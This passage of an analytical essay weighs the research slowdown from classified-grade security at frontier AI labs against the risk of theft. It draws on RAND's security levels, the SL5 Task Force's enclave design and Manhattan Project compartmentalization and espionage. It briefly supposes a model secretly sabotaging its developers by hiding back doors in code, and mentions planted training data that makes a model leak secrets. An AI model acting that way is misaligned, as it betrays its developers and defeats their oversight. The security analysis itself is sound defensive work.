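Ho and colleagues estimated how fast better methods improve efficiency. They began with three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in computing power, so comparing them shows how much extra computing power improves ability. They then looked at the best models from all companies and attributed any improvement that computing power couldn't explain to better methods.

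The central estimate is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold a year. The range runs from no improvement to 50-fold because the results differed across the three families. At the central rate, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 units of ability a year, more than half of what the best models actually gained.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in AI ability, and that a developer could stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data.

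This weakens Alexander's argument that America leads mainly because it has more chips. Chips still help the leader find new methods, but a rival who obtains those methods can skip many of the experiments. If methods improve sixfold a year, about seven months of progress would offset the threefold rise in computing costs that Aschenbrenner expected from American export limits. At the slower rate in RAND's study, it would take a year.

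Faster progress in methods makes theft more valuable. It also increases the progress lost to security, because security most slows the people who develop those methods. If progress came mainly from buying more chips, a researcher's four-day wait for a file would matter less.

### What a short lead means for security

A slowdown is more dangerous when the lead is short, but the lead can still survive a small one. If the lead is 93 days, as Raschka puts it, a 5% slowdown would shorten it by 18 days in a year.

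On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. According to 机器之心, it would use the time to secure its weights and study how to make AI behave as intended. Six weeks is 45% of a 93-day lead, but the lead may shrink by less than six weeks because other research can continue during the delay.

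The danger is also smaller if rivals' progress depends on the leader's. In the break-even model, rivals keep up their pace whatever the leader does. But if half of a rival's progress comes from copying the leader's products and ideas, a 10% slowdown by the leader would slow the rival by 5%, and the lead would shrink by 0.6 months a year instead of 1.2.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies' progress depends on the American leader's. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. If Chinese companies had kept their old pace, the gap should have widened, yet the average lag in Dborin's analysis stayed flat. They may have sped up by copying the leader or by adopting the same new methods on their own. A slower leader would hold them back only if they had relied on copying.

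A short lead also means that a thief gains less time. Someone who steals the weights of a released model gets a few months ahead of where their own work would have taken them. But a thief inside the company could take an unreleased model. If counting unreleased models lengthens the lead from three months to five, the slowdown worth accepting roughly doubles, from 13% to 27%. These figures assume the theft risks in the break-even table and no theft from the hardened project.

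AI also advances more in a few months than it used to. The 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to AP's (2026) account of METR's assessment, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, stealing three months of its work yields as much as stealing six months did before.

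A short lead weakens the case for security that slows research, because a theft would erase fewer months of lead. Someone who believes the lead is only weeks long should accept very little slowdown to protect it, unless they fear what the thief would do with the model more than losing the race.

### Whether releasing less would slow copiers

A project with classified-grade security might sell less access to its models, or none. That would slow anyone who depends on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 in-house until August, Moonshot couldn't have used its answers to train K3.

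However, Moonshot could have used other models. The agencies' list of copied models includes some from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, 3 points below Fable 5.2. At the recent pace of Anthropic's internal models, that is less than four weeks of progress, and the true difference may be smaller because Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings. If one company stopped selling its best model, it would therefore delay copiers by only a few weeks. A longer delay would require all the leading American companies to withhold their best models, and each could earn more by selling its own.

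Withholding also costs the company revenue it needs for chips and staff. The agencies recommend cheaper defences, such as watching for suspicious accounts, sharing warnings between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as such defences improve. These measures don't slow research, although paying customers who are wrongly suspected will get worse answers.

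Withholding a project's models could add months to the lead if distillation is the main reason for China's progress, as Washington says in the dispute that Reuters described. But if the people familiar with Chinese developers are right, rivals would still catch up through their own research, and the project would have given up its income.

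## What RAND and the SL5 designers would require of an AI company

Two groups have detailed what classified-grade security would require of an AI company. Researchers at RAND listed the measures a company would need against five grades of attacker. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers, then designed a network meant to keep out the strongest attackers while research continues. Neither group has quantified the slowdown, but their plans show what would cause it and which parts of it a company could postpone.

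### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, led by Sella Nevo, described 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should stop. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, used the same five kinds of attacker to define levels for protecting algorithmic insights, ISL1 to ISL5.

| Level | Attacker | Time spent | Budget |
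|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

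Level 5, the most expensive level, offers less certainty than the others. A level 4 system should "likely thwart most" of the attacks it is designed to stop, while for level 5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system would do so.

A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. RAND gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would spare researchers many restrictions, because a company can keep weights off laptops, as the 2024 scale requires from SL2 up, but can't keep insights off them.

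When the task force began, most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, well short of SL5, according to an informal estimate by its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), in *Security*.

### How RAND drew up the insight levels

RAND relied mainly on expert opinion. For a workshop in May 2025, ten experts in San Francisco and ten working remotely in their own time filled in worksheets, marking which attacks each kind of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The researchers turned the answers into scores and adjusted the defences at levels where they seemed too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

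The final list has 44 ways to steal a company's insights, 38 of them from the earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching or listening to people. Spies can observe a building from outside or from within, read a screen over someone's shoulder, draw secrets out of employees in conversation, or learn them from former employees. In the sixth, an attacker plants training data that makes a model leak secrets later. Many of the defences restrict staff because firewalls can't stop people from revealing secrets in conversation.

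Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research. Most of the others worked in security, and three specialised in human spying. They could judge how a spy would get in better than how much a defence would slow research, so RAND's list of attacks deserves more weight than its remarks about lost research.

### What a researcher loses at each level

At ISL1, a researcher would hardly notice the security. The company monitors its laptops for intrusions and requires a second proof of identity at login. Dr. Chen, RAND's hypothetical researcher, can still open another team's files and read its whole training recipe, and so can anyone who steals one employee's login.

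At ISL2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary. There are no codewords or forms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden at this level as minimal, which seems right for most of the measures, such as encrypted laptops and approved browser extensions. But Dr. Chen no longer sees the full recipe, so she has no chance of noticing something she hadn't asked about. The higher levels make the summary slower to get, but she already loses that chance at ISL2, which RAND treats as ordinary good practice.

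RAND expects the constraints to become noticeable at ISL3. The company divides its secrets into compartments with codewords, and staff sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment they enter. It bans personal devices from research work and allows USB drives only as monitored exceptions. Research machines can open only approved websites, and software limits copying and screenshots. The company also starts vetting outside software at this level, which tends to leave researchers with older tools, as happens on the government's classified networks.

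Dr. Chen now needs permission from the owner of the recipe's compartment. A researcher inside it writes her a summary, and the transfer sets off an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. This process is slow, but defence contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar rules.

ISL4 restricts how people work and what they do outside work. The systems that run the most sensitive methods have no internet connection, and the buildings have no Wi-Fi. Phones are banned from certain rooms. AI coding assistants have to run inside the company. Researchers need approval for foreign travel and for any paper or blog post that might touch on sensitive work. They can log in remotely only from a few approved offices, so they can't work from home. People with access to the most sensitive insights have to report relationships that a spy could exploit,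 and guards may search anyone leaving a secure area.

Some ISL4 measures could also interfere with the research itself. The operating system tracks copies and extracts of sensitive files, so any document Dr. Chen bases on the other team's summary inherits its restrictions. After a year of such exchanges, much of her team's work could fall under another team's rules. The company also gives out slightly altered versions of training recipes, so that it can trace a leaked version to whoever received it. A researcher who built on an altered recipe could waste weeks, unless the company changed only details that don't matter.

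ISL5 bans remote work on insights. Only people with a government clearance, or equivalent vetting, may see the protected insights, and they may discuss them only in approved places. The company may forbid some of them to travel to risky destinations or require them to live on site or next door. It makes no exceptions, even when somebody urgently needs access to repair a failed system.

The most sensitive methods would also have to run on systems software with a mathematical proof of correctness, such as seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers would have to adapt their programs to it or wait for someone else to adapt them.

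### Why one compartment per person is hard

At ISL5, a person can work in only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. Transferring to another requires a formal review and, in some cases, a waiting period. This limit is especially hard in AI research because choices about a model's design, data and training affect each other.

One of RAND's examples of an important insight, the Chinchilla result published in 2022, shows the difficulty. Researchers found that many large models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that the same computing power would achieve more with a smaller model and more text. To discover this, they had to vary model size and the amount of data together.

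One of RAND's sample schemes strictly separates new model designs from methods of processing training data. An expert on one side could ask the other side for a particular result, but nobody could freely explore how the two interact. If the rule also applied to research directors, they couldn't look for connections between the two either.

Putting both teams in one compartment would speed up research, but a single spy there would learn more. Compartments at ISL5 are meant to make an attacker recruit another person, or break into another building, for each part of the secret. The company also has to set the boundaries before it knows which fields will prove connected.

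### A cost that experts accept but nobody has measured

RAND gives no figure for the slowdown at any level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the burden only in words, as minimal at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable at ISL3, and likely to reshape the whole organisation at ISL4 and ISL5.

The experts agreed that the cost was high but disagreed about whether the benefit justified it. RAND leaves that question to each company because the answer depends on how valuable the company's insights are. In the break-even model, this value is the part of the lead that a theft would erase. Experts can therefore agree on how much a measure slows research and still give opposite advice.

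The experts also disagreed about soundproof rooms, radio shielding and other physical protection. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states. This dispute matters less for the speed of research than the ones about compartments and tools, because shielding, though expensive, doesn't delay experiments once it is built.

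### A design that tries to keep researchers working

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Its leaders thought that AI companies couldn't simply copy the government's approach to security. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that clearances take too long, that many important engineers aren't American citizens, and that hardly any would move to a data centre in the desert. Thiergart also warned that extreme compartmentalization would bring "prohibitive productivity costs".

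*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, proposes a private network with no connection to the outside world. The network can join several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, so engineers don't have to live near the data centre. At least two encryption devices from different makers protect each link, in case one has a flaw.

This network contains smaller, more heavily guarded areas called Weight Enclaves. They hold the protected models and every system that has to read the weights, including training systems. Only tested and digitally signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write code there interactively, trying one line at a time.

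Researchers have more freedom in the rest of the network, where they can run code without full human review as long as it runs on a confined machine with few privileges. A main reason for this is to let AI models carry out research. The model stays in the enclave and writes experiments that run outside it.

The enclave's hardware also limits how fast data can leave, so that a thief can't copy the weights in a reasonable time. Thiergart and colleagues haven't set the limit yet, so the figures in this example are invented. If the weights take up one terabyte and the hardware lets out 100 kilobytes a second, a thief who used the whole limit day and night would need about 116 days to copy them. At six bytes a word, the same limit lets the model send out about 17,000 words a second, about as many as 4,000 people can read in that time.

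That is plenty for human readers but might not be enough for thousands of AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan that a weaker model can carry out. Both would save capacity, but the first would show researchers less of how the model reached its answer, and the second would give them less of its help.

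The same limit would not protect an insight, because a 20-page training recipe takes up about 60 kilobytes and would pass through in less than a second. To protect the recipe, the company has to rely on the outer air gap and its staff.

### What the design would still cost

A company couldn't sell access to a model kept on this network, because the network has no public connection. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. Before a company reaches that point, the lost income could be a larger burden than the lost working time.

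Training would also become harder to spread across several data centres. Enclaves can't connect to each other, so large transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make training across sites impossible. They mention the speculative idea of exchanging updates on drives once a day, and have asked for better ideas.

Safety researchers who study a model's inner workings would be slowed more than most of their colleagues. They need direct access to the weights, so their code has to run in the enclave, where each new piece of analysis must be tested and signed before it runs. Someone who normally tries 20 small variations in an afternoon might have to choose two. This supports the earlier worry that strict security slows safety research more than other AI research.

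The rules about rooms may be stricter than the designers intended. Staff vetting has five tiers so that most employees can pass lighter checks than the people responsible for the model weights. But staff may access the network only from a "Red Zone", a hardened and usually windowless room with no wireless devices or video calls. Only people in the top tier may enter one without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. If the rules are read literally, an ordinary researcher would need either top-tier vetting or an escort all day.

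The task force does not yet know how much these requirements slow people down. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a project description from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" as part of the group's work. The group is also building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the group's engineers. A trial in which researchers did the same tasks inside and outside such a site would measure the slowdown, for which neither RAND nor the standard has a figure.

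### New hardware and security-critical code

The enclave is easiest to defend if its software is small and rarely changes, but AI companies keep changing their hardware. New chips and network equipment need new code, and some of that code controls who can reach which data. Buyers can also program some recent network equipment themselves. A company expanding quickly might add several kinds of chip at once. It would then have to leave the chips idle while reviewers checked the code, or use code that nobody had properly checked.

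The security rules add to this turnover. At ISL4, companies have to replace critical hardware at short, fixed intervals. Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that keep their memory secret from the computer that hosts them, even if an attacker controls that computer. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because part of the protection depends on the host's processor. To reach SL5, a company would therefore have to adopt new hardware and then review the code that came with it.

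AI could write and review such code much faster than people can, but a model that secretly worked against its developers could hide a back door in it. A company might give the job only to an older model it trusted, or require a mathematical proof that the code meets a human-written specification. The problem would also shrink if companies kept buying most of their chips from a few makers, since they'd have fewer kinds of equipment to support. If none of this works, the project will lose computing power as well as working time to the delay.

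### What to build early and what to leave until later

A company doesn't have to take on all these burdens at once. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore covers the steps that take years to prepare, most of which hardly affect researchers.

Secure buildings have to be planned early, and chips even earlier. Chipmakers have to include the security features before they finish a design, so a company that asks for them once the chips are on sale is too late. RAND also lists supplier vetting and a staff screening system among the measures to start early. A company can also write its travel rules years before it enforces them.

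Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to do much of this with government help. The defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to harden and verify AI software. Other agencies would pass protective technology to chip-makers and design background checks that don't delay hiring too much.

The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot sites that could run AI models but not train large new ones. Engineers could use them to find design faults before building full-sized data centres, and the sites could hold a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Full-sized data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies.

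Nevo argues that having these tools ready doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right, because preparation takes far more money than research time. It does slow research a little, since engineers who harden software can't build other things, and chips in a pilot site can't be used for training elsewhere. The lasting slowdown begins once a company uses the tools.

A company can start smaller preparations right away. Yonatan Cale's *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short post for an AI company's head of security, suggests laying extra network cables and leaving them unused for now. It also suggests recording, with employees' consent, which websites they visit, and looking for a substitute for each. For example, the company could download Wikipedia, and give some employees a separate computer for social media to see if they like it.

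Cale also recommends testing awkward tools on real engineers. The security team might offer a safer way to access model weights, and if the engineers find it too cumbersome, they go back to the old way while the team improves the new one. Such trials could reduce both the disruption of the move and the lasting slowdown, because the company would end up with better tools. A company that waits for an emergency has to impose whatever it can put together quickly. This is a practical reason to believe Aschenbrenner's claim that tightening security early hurts less.

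Measures that researchers would feel every day, such as cutting off the internet, limiting travel and confining people to one compartment, are best left until last. But until the company moves into a secure building, spies can keep stealing insights, and the company can't take those back later. It therefore makes sense to adopt ISL1 and ISL2 now, guard the weights next, and apply the harshest rules first to the few people who know the most valuable methods.

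Even a well-prepared switch could use up a short lead. If research ran at half its usual pace during the six months of activation, the project would lose three months of progress, roughly the whole American lead in released models. At 80% of the usual pace, it would lose 1.2 months. Preparation helps most if it keeps research moving during those six months.

The timetable may also be too slow. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach SL5. If the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter are right that such automation is close, a company that plans to be ready in 2028 will not have SL5 security when its models are most worth stealing.

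## The Manhattan Project: compartments, speed and Soviet espionage

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, was close to a full-scale trial of classified-grade security. It used isolated sites, compartments, clearances and mail censorship. It tested a bomb less than three years after the Army began building one, but Soviet spies worked in its most important laboratory.

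### Groves's rules

Physicists started the secrecy themselves. In 1939, refugees from Europe asked their colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, and most American scientists agreed during 1940. In June 1940, the civilian agency in charge of uranium research adopted clearances and compartments, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history. The Army took over in 1942 and, under General Leslie Groves, extended the compartments to almost everything the project did.

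The need-to-know rule applied to every employee, and staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. The Army split up factory blueprints so that nobody saw too much of a plant, and it made contractors build and assemble equipment in different places. It gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what they were making.

Laboratories that wanted to exchange data needed a written agreement. In June 1943, Groves negotiated one with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and Arthur Compton, who ran the plutonium research in Chicago. The two laboratories could share only information that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could pass on this information, and it excluded anything about weapons, production reactors or schedules. For the most sensitive questions, Oppenheimer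 or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

The Army wanted to keep Germany from spying on the project, sabotaging it or speeding up a bomb of its own. Groves also thought compartments made people work faster. He wrote that they "improved overall efficiency by making our people stick to their knitting", since the project existed to build a weapon, not to satisfy curiosity.

Groves had a point about the factories, where most of the staff worked. A worker could watch a dial at a uranium plant without knowing much physics. *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995) describes the research of the historian Stanley Goldberg, who credited Groves with dividing an enormous task into manageable pieces and putting them back together.

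The claim is much weaker for research. Before Los Alamos opened, Richard Feynman, then a graduate student at Princeton, toured the Chicago laboratory and asked each group to explain its problems. In his recollections, *Los Alamos from Below* (1976), he describes suggesting a method that took half an hour to solve a problem one group had been working on for three months. The agreement of June 1943 would have made such a tour much harder.

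Groves broke his own rules when following them could have meant losing someone he needed. An Army counterintelligence officer reported in 1943 that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and suggested training a possible replacement. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance anyway. A year earlier, the Navy had refused to clear Compton over petitions he had signed. Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, overruled the Navy, as Wellerstein recounts in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Ordinary vetting could therefore have deprived the project of the directors of both laboratories.

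### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the Chicago physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, blamed the compartments for delaying the bomb. After the war he told a committee of Congress that the United States could have had it 18 months earlier. He said scientists hadn't put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment", and so had failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, to make bombs.

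The effort to build a bomb, as opposed to studying whether one was possible, began only in late 1942. To finish eighteen months earlier, in January 1944, at the same pace, it would have had to begin around spring 1941. The delay Szilard described therefore happened mostly before Groves arrived, under the milder rules of the civilian agencies.

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy gives a fairly clear account of what went wrong in the early American programme in 1941. American scientists had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to build during the war. A British committee concluded that it might not be very hard for the United States and sent over a report, but the chairman of the American uranium committee didn't share it. A British visitor eventually came to find out what had happened to the report, and persuaded Bush and other senior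 scientists that it was right. Bush then took control of the research and sped it up.

This partly supports Szilard, because the people who had the crucial knowledge did nothing about it. But Wellerstein describes one official failing to share a report, not a rule against sharing it. A looser system might still have helped, since the report could have reached American physicists by another route.

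Lack of money also delayed the early work. In the summer of 1939, Szilard wanted about $35,000 worth of graphite and uranium for a chain reaction. Columbia University was reluctant to pay and the Army and Navy refused, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Yet by that November the government's uranium committee had said an atomic bomb was a possibility, as Smyth records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official report on the project.

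Szilard himself gave a different explanation during the war. Szilard (1942) wrote in a memorandum to Compton that the work was slow because too many organisations shared responsibility for it and, to a lesser extent, because of the general attitude toward creative scientists. According to another memorandum, uranium metal production fell between two divisions of the laboratory, so nobody had clear authority to deal with a promising supplier.

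Secrecy did get in his way. He still lacked a full clearance and couldn't discuss one of his own ideas for an explosion with Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, two of his oldest friends. He also sent Compton a separate memorandum on secrecy. But when he explained to Compton why the whole project was slow, he didn't list compartments among the main causes.

Szilard had reason to resent the security system by the time he testified. Groves had drafted a letter in October 1942 asking for him to be interned as an enemy alien, and had agents follow him for the rest of the war. Szilard's estimate of 18 months may still be right, but it isn't a neutral one.

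The project hardly fell behind its schedule after 1942, which suggests that Groves's tighter rules did not cause a long delay. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*, Hilberry, Compton's right-hand man, recalled the forecast that Compton gave in May 1942 for plutonium, the other material that could fuel a bomb.

| Milestone | Compton's forecast | What happened |
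|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | 1 January 1943 | 2 December 1942 |
| First gram of plutonium | 1 January 1944 | 24 December 1943 |
| First kilogram of plutonium | 1 January 1945 | About two weeks late |

In late 1942, Vannevar Bush predicted that bomb production would start around the beginning of 1945. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, about six months late. Wellerstein calls it something of a coincidence that the prediction was so close, because the project didn't build the bomb quite as Bush had expected.

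The schedule is weak evidence that compartments didn't slow the project, because Compton and Bush made their forecasts when compartments already existed. An open project might have gone faster. The project also had enough money and labour to make up for time that a poorer project would have lost. Bush expected it to cost $400 million, and it cost $2 billion. Groves got it the highest priority rating for materials by threatening to tell the president that the official in charge had refused. At its peak the project employed 160,000 people.

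Other scientists also thought the compartments did damage. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, complaining of having to work "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton asked in December 1942 for more people to be exempt from the compartments. Even James Franck, who conceded after the war that the Army had to be unrelenting, said secrecy had wasted talent and time.

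More information passed between compartments than the rules allowed, which would have limited the delay. Szilard himself said that important matters gradually leaked through anyway, and he helped spread them. Hilberry recalled that the Chicago laboratory never gave Szilard a fixed task and used him as a "communication device" who carried ideas from group to group. Compartments probably did slow the bomb, but it is hard to believe that they alone delayed it by 18 months.

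### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Groves made his largest exception to compartmentalization at the laboratory that designed the bomb. Oppenheimer held an evening meeting there about once a week. Somebody reported on progress for an hour, and then the audience asked questions and offered ideas. John Manley, one of Oppenheimer's main assistants, guessed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Manley's Interview (1965)* that 400 people came. New arrivals heard lectures on the whole problem of the bomb. A smaller group of division leaders decided policy.

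Los Alamos still had limits on sharing information. Wellerstein describes Oppenheimer's June 1943 memorandum on the subject as an attempt at a compromise between the free exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's compartments.

Groves probably accepted this for two reasons. According to Manley, he trusted Oppenheimer with the laboratory's scientific direction and didn't interfere. The site also made open discussion less risky. The project had put the laboratory on a remote mesa because it feared that universities couldn't keep secrets. Fences, guards and mail censors meant that a physicist who knew everything had few outsiders to tell. The barrier had gaps, however, and Feynman recalled finding a hole that workmen had cut in the fence, then walking in through it and out by the gate until the sergeant noticed.

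The SL5 Task Force's design for an AI company has the same general structure, with a strong barrier around the whole network and more freedom inside it. Scientists at Los Alamos worked very fast under that arrangement. The first test came 28 months after the first of them arrived, according to Atomic Archive's *Designing the Bomb*.

This freedom did not extend beyond Los Alamos, though. Oppenheimer and Teller, who later argued for much less secrecy in weapons research, both worried in 1943 that Los Alamos had too little contact with the other laboratories. The lack of contact nearly caused a disaster at another site.

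### Feynman's two stories

The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, but the staff at Oak Ridge kept getting the measurement wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to visit to see what they were doing. The Army objected because it wanted to keep all of Los Alamos's knowledge in one place, but it eventually allowed the visit.

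Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said yes. The senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people below them knew even less.

The Army had concluded there was no danger because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium far more readily. By Feynman's account, less than a tenth of that amount in water, perhaps as little as a hundredth, could start a reaction and release deadly radiation.

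Oppenheimer sent Feynman to inspect the plant, and Feynman found conditions worse than Segrè had reported. One room held boxes of uranium, with many more just behind the wall. The staff could easily fix the problems by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman said that people couldn't follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos wouldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel agreed after five minutes. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

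Feynman believed the plant would have blown up if nobody had looked into the problem. An accident would have set the project back far more than an occasional day's wait for a file. Estimates of how much security slows research usually include routine waiting but omit rare mistakes like this one, which people make because they don't know what they are handling.

His second story is about the group at Los Alamos that calculated how much energy the bomb would release, using IBM business machines that read punched cards. The Army had recruited bright young men with engineering ability to run the machines but told them nothing about what the numbers meant. The group finished three problems in nine months.

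Feynman took over the group, and Oppenheimer got special permission from the security staff for Feynman to tell the men what their work was for. They were thrilled. They began working at night without supervision and inventing better methods, and they finished nine problems in three months. This was nine times their earlier rate, which Feynman rounded to nearly ten.

Learning the purpose of its work can't account for all of this, because the group got an attentive manager at the same time. The previous supervisor, Stanley Frankel, had become so absorbed in playing with the machines that he had stopped supervising anybody. The group also began running two or three problems through the machines at once.

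The ninefold figure is doubtful too. Later in the same piece, Feynman recalls a colleague saying that the group was finishing nearly two problems a month, which would be about a sixfold gain. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports a smaller gain, from three months per calculation to less than three weeks. Feynman loved a good story, and everything in *Los Alamos from Below* comes from his own memories, published three decades later.

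Still, even a small share of a gain this large would matter. If output rose only fourfold and the explanation accounted for a tenth of the increase, secrecy would have been slowing the group by nearly a quarter. The remedy took one lecture, which is much less work than a clearance or an air gap requires.

### What the spies took

The project had intelligence offices in 11 places across the country, and its agents caught several spies. In early 1943 they learned that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to a Soviet consular official through members of the Communist Party. In 1944 the FBI found a Soviet agent who had obtained considerable technical information from the Chicago laboratory. The laboratories dismissed the suspects.

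Nobody caught the Soviet spies at Los Alamos until after the war. The National Counterintelligence Center considers their spying the most successful of the war, judged by how useful the information was.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. In January 1950 he confessed to giving the Soviet Union top-secret information about the design of the weapons, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). Feynman, a friend from the dormitory, once borrowed Fuchs's car without knowing that Fuchs used it to carry secrets to Santa Fe.

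Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he told the Soviets about implosion, according to *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, an article on the commercial aviation site MiGFlug. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, also passed secrets to the Soviets. In 2019, historians identified a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, according to The Moscow Times article *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

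Oppenheimer's open meetings at Los Alamos probably helped Soviet spies, because someone who hears progress reports from the whole laboratory can tell a foreign government more than someone confined to one team. But Los Alamos also had the secrets most worth stealing, so the Soviet Union would have wanted spies there under any rules. Spies also got into Berkeley and Chicago, where the compartments were stricter, though the compartments may have limited what each spy could learn.

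In 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". The compartments had kept the full secret to a small group, but they did not protect it from Fuchs, a spy within that group.

The isolation of Los Alamos had a similar weakness. Scientists there could not easily meet Soviet officials, whom the Americans were also watching, so the Soviets used a courier. Wellerstein describes how Harry Gold, an inconspicuous man, carried material between the scientists and the officials.

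Moscow could also get American secrets through Britain. According to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, the British atomic programme was Moscow's chief source on the project for a couple of years. Britain and the United States exchanged information, so guards and fences in New Mexico couldn't protect information the British already had.

### What the theft was worth

The United States tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, 49 months later. Dean estimated that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that the spies together sped it up by about two years. These are informed guesses, because nobody can know how the Soviet programme would have gone without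 spies.

If they are right, espionage removed between a fifth and a third of an American lead that would otherwise have been five to six years. That is far less than the total loss in Aschenbrenner's comparison. The Soviet Union had a bomb design but still had to find uranium and build reactors and factories. Bush told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in how to construct the bombs and manufacture their materials. Stolen model weights would save a thief more work, since they run on computers the thief may already own. A stolen training recipe is closer to a bomb design, because the thief still has to do the training.

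Under the break-even model, strict security would have been worth a delay of up to roughly 12 to 24 months if it had been certain to prevent a theft that would otherwise certainly have happened. Szilard's 18 months is in the middle of that range. But the security didn't prevent the theft, so any delay it caused added to the loss from espionage. This calculation counts only the lead over the Soviet Union, but Groves had designed his rules mainly against Germany.

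### Rivals far behind

It is hard to judge how well the secrecy worked against Germany. Wellerstein (2013) found almost nothing published on the question in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, and warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that it knew nothing. American counterintelligence found no sign of German spying on the project during the war. But the secrecy was not complete. Seven Indian scientists who visited the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee, and said they had worked out for themselves that the Americans were making atomic bombs.

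Germany turned out to be no competition. An American mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe found scattered pieces of basic science that the Americans had finished two years earlier, according to Winter (2018), a blog post on the project. Scientists at Los Alamos knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, according to CERN Courier. So even if compartments delayed the bomb by 18 months, no rival was close enough to take advantage. The same delay today would be about five times as long as the American lead in released AI models.

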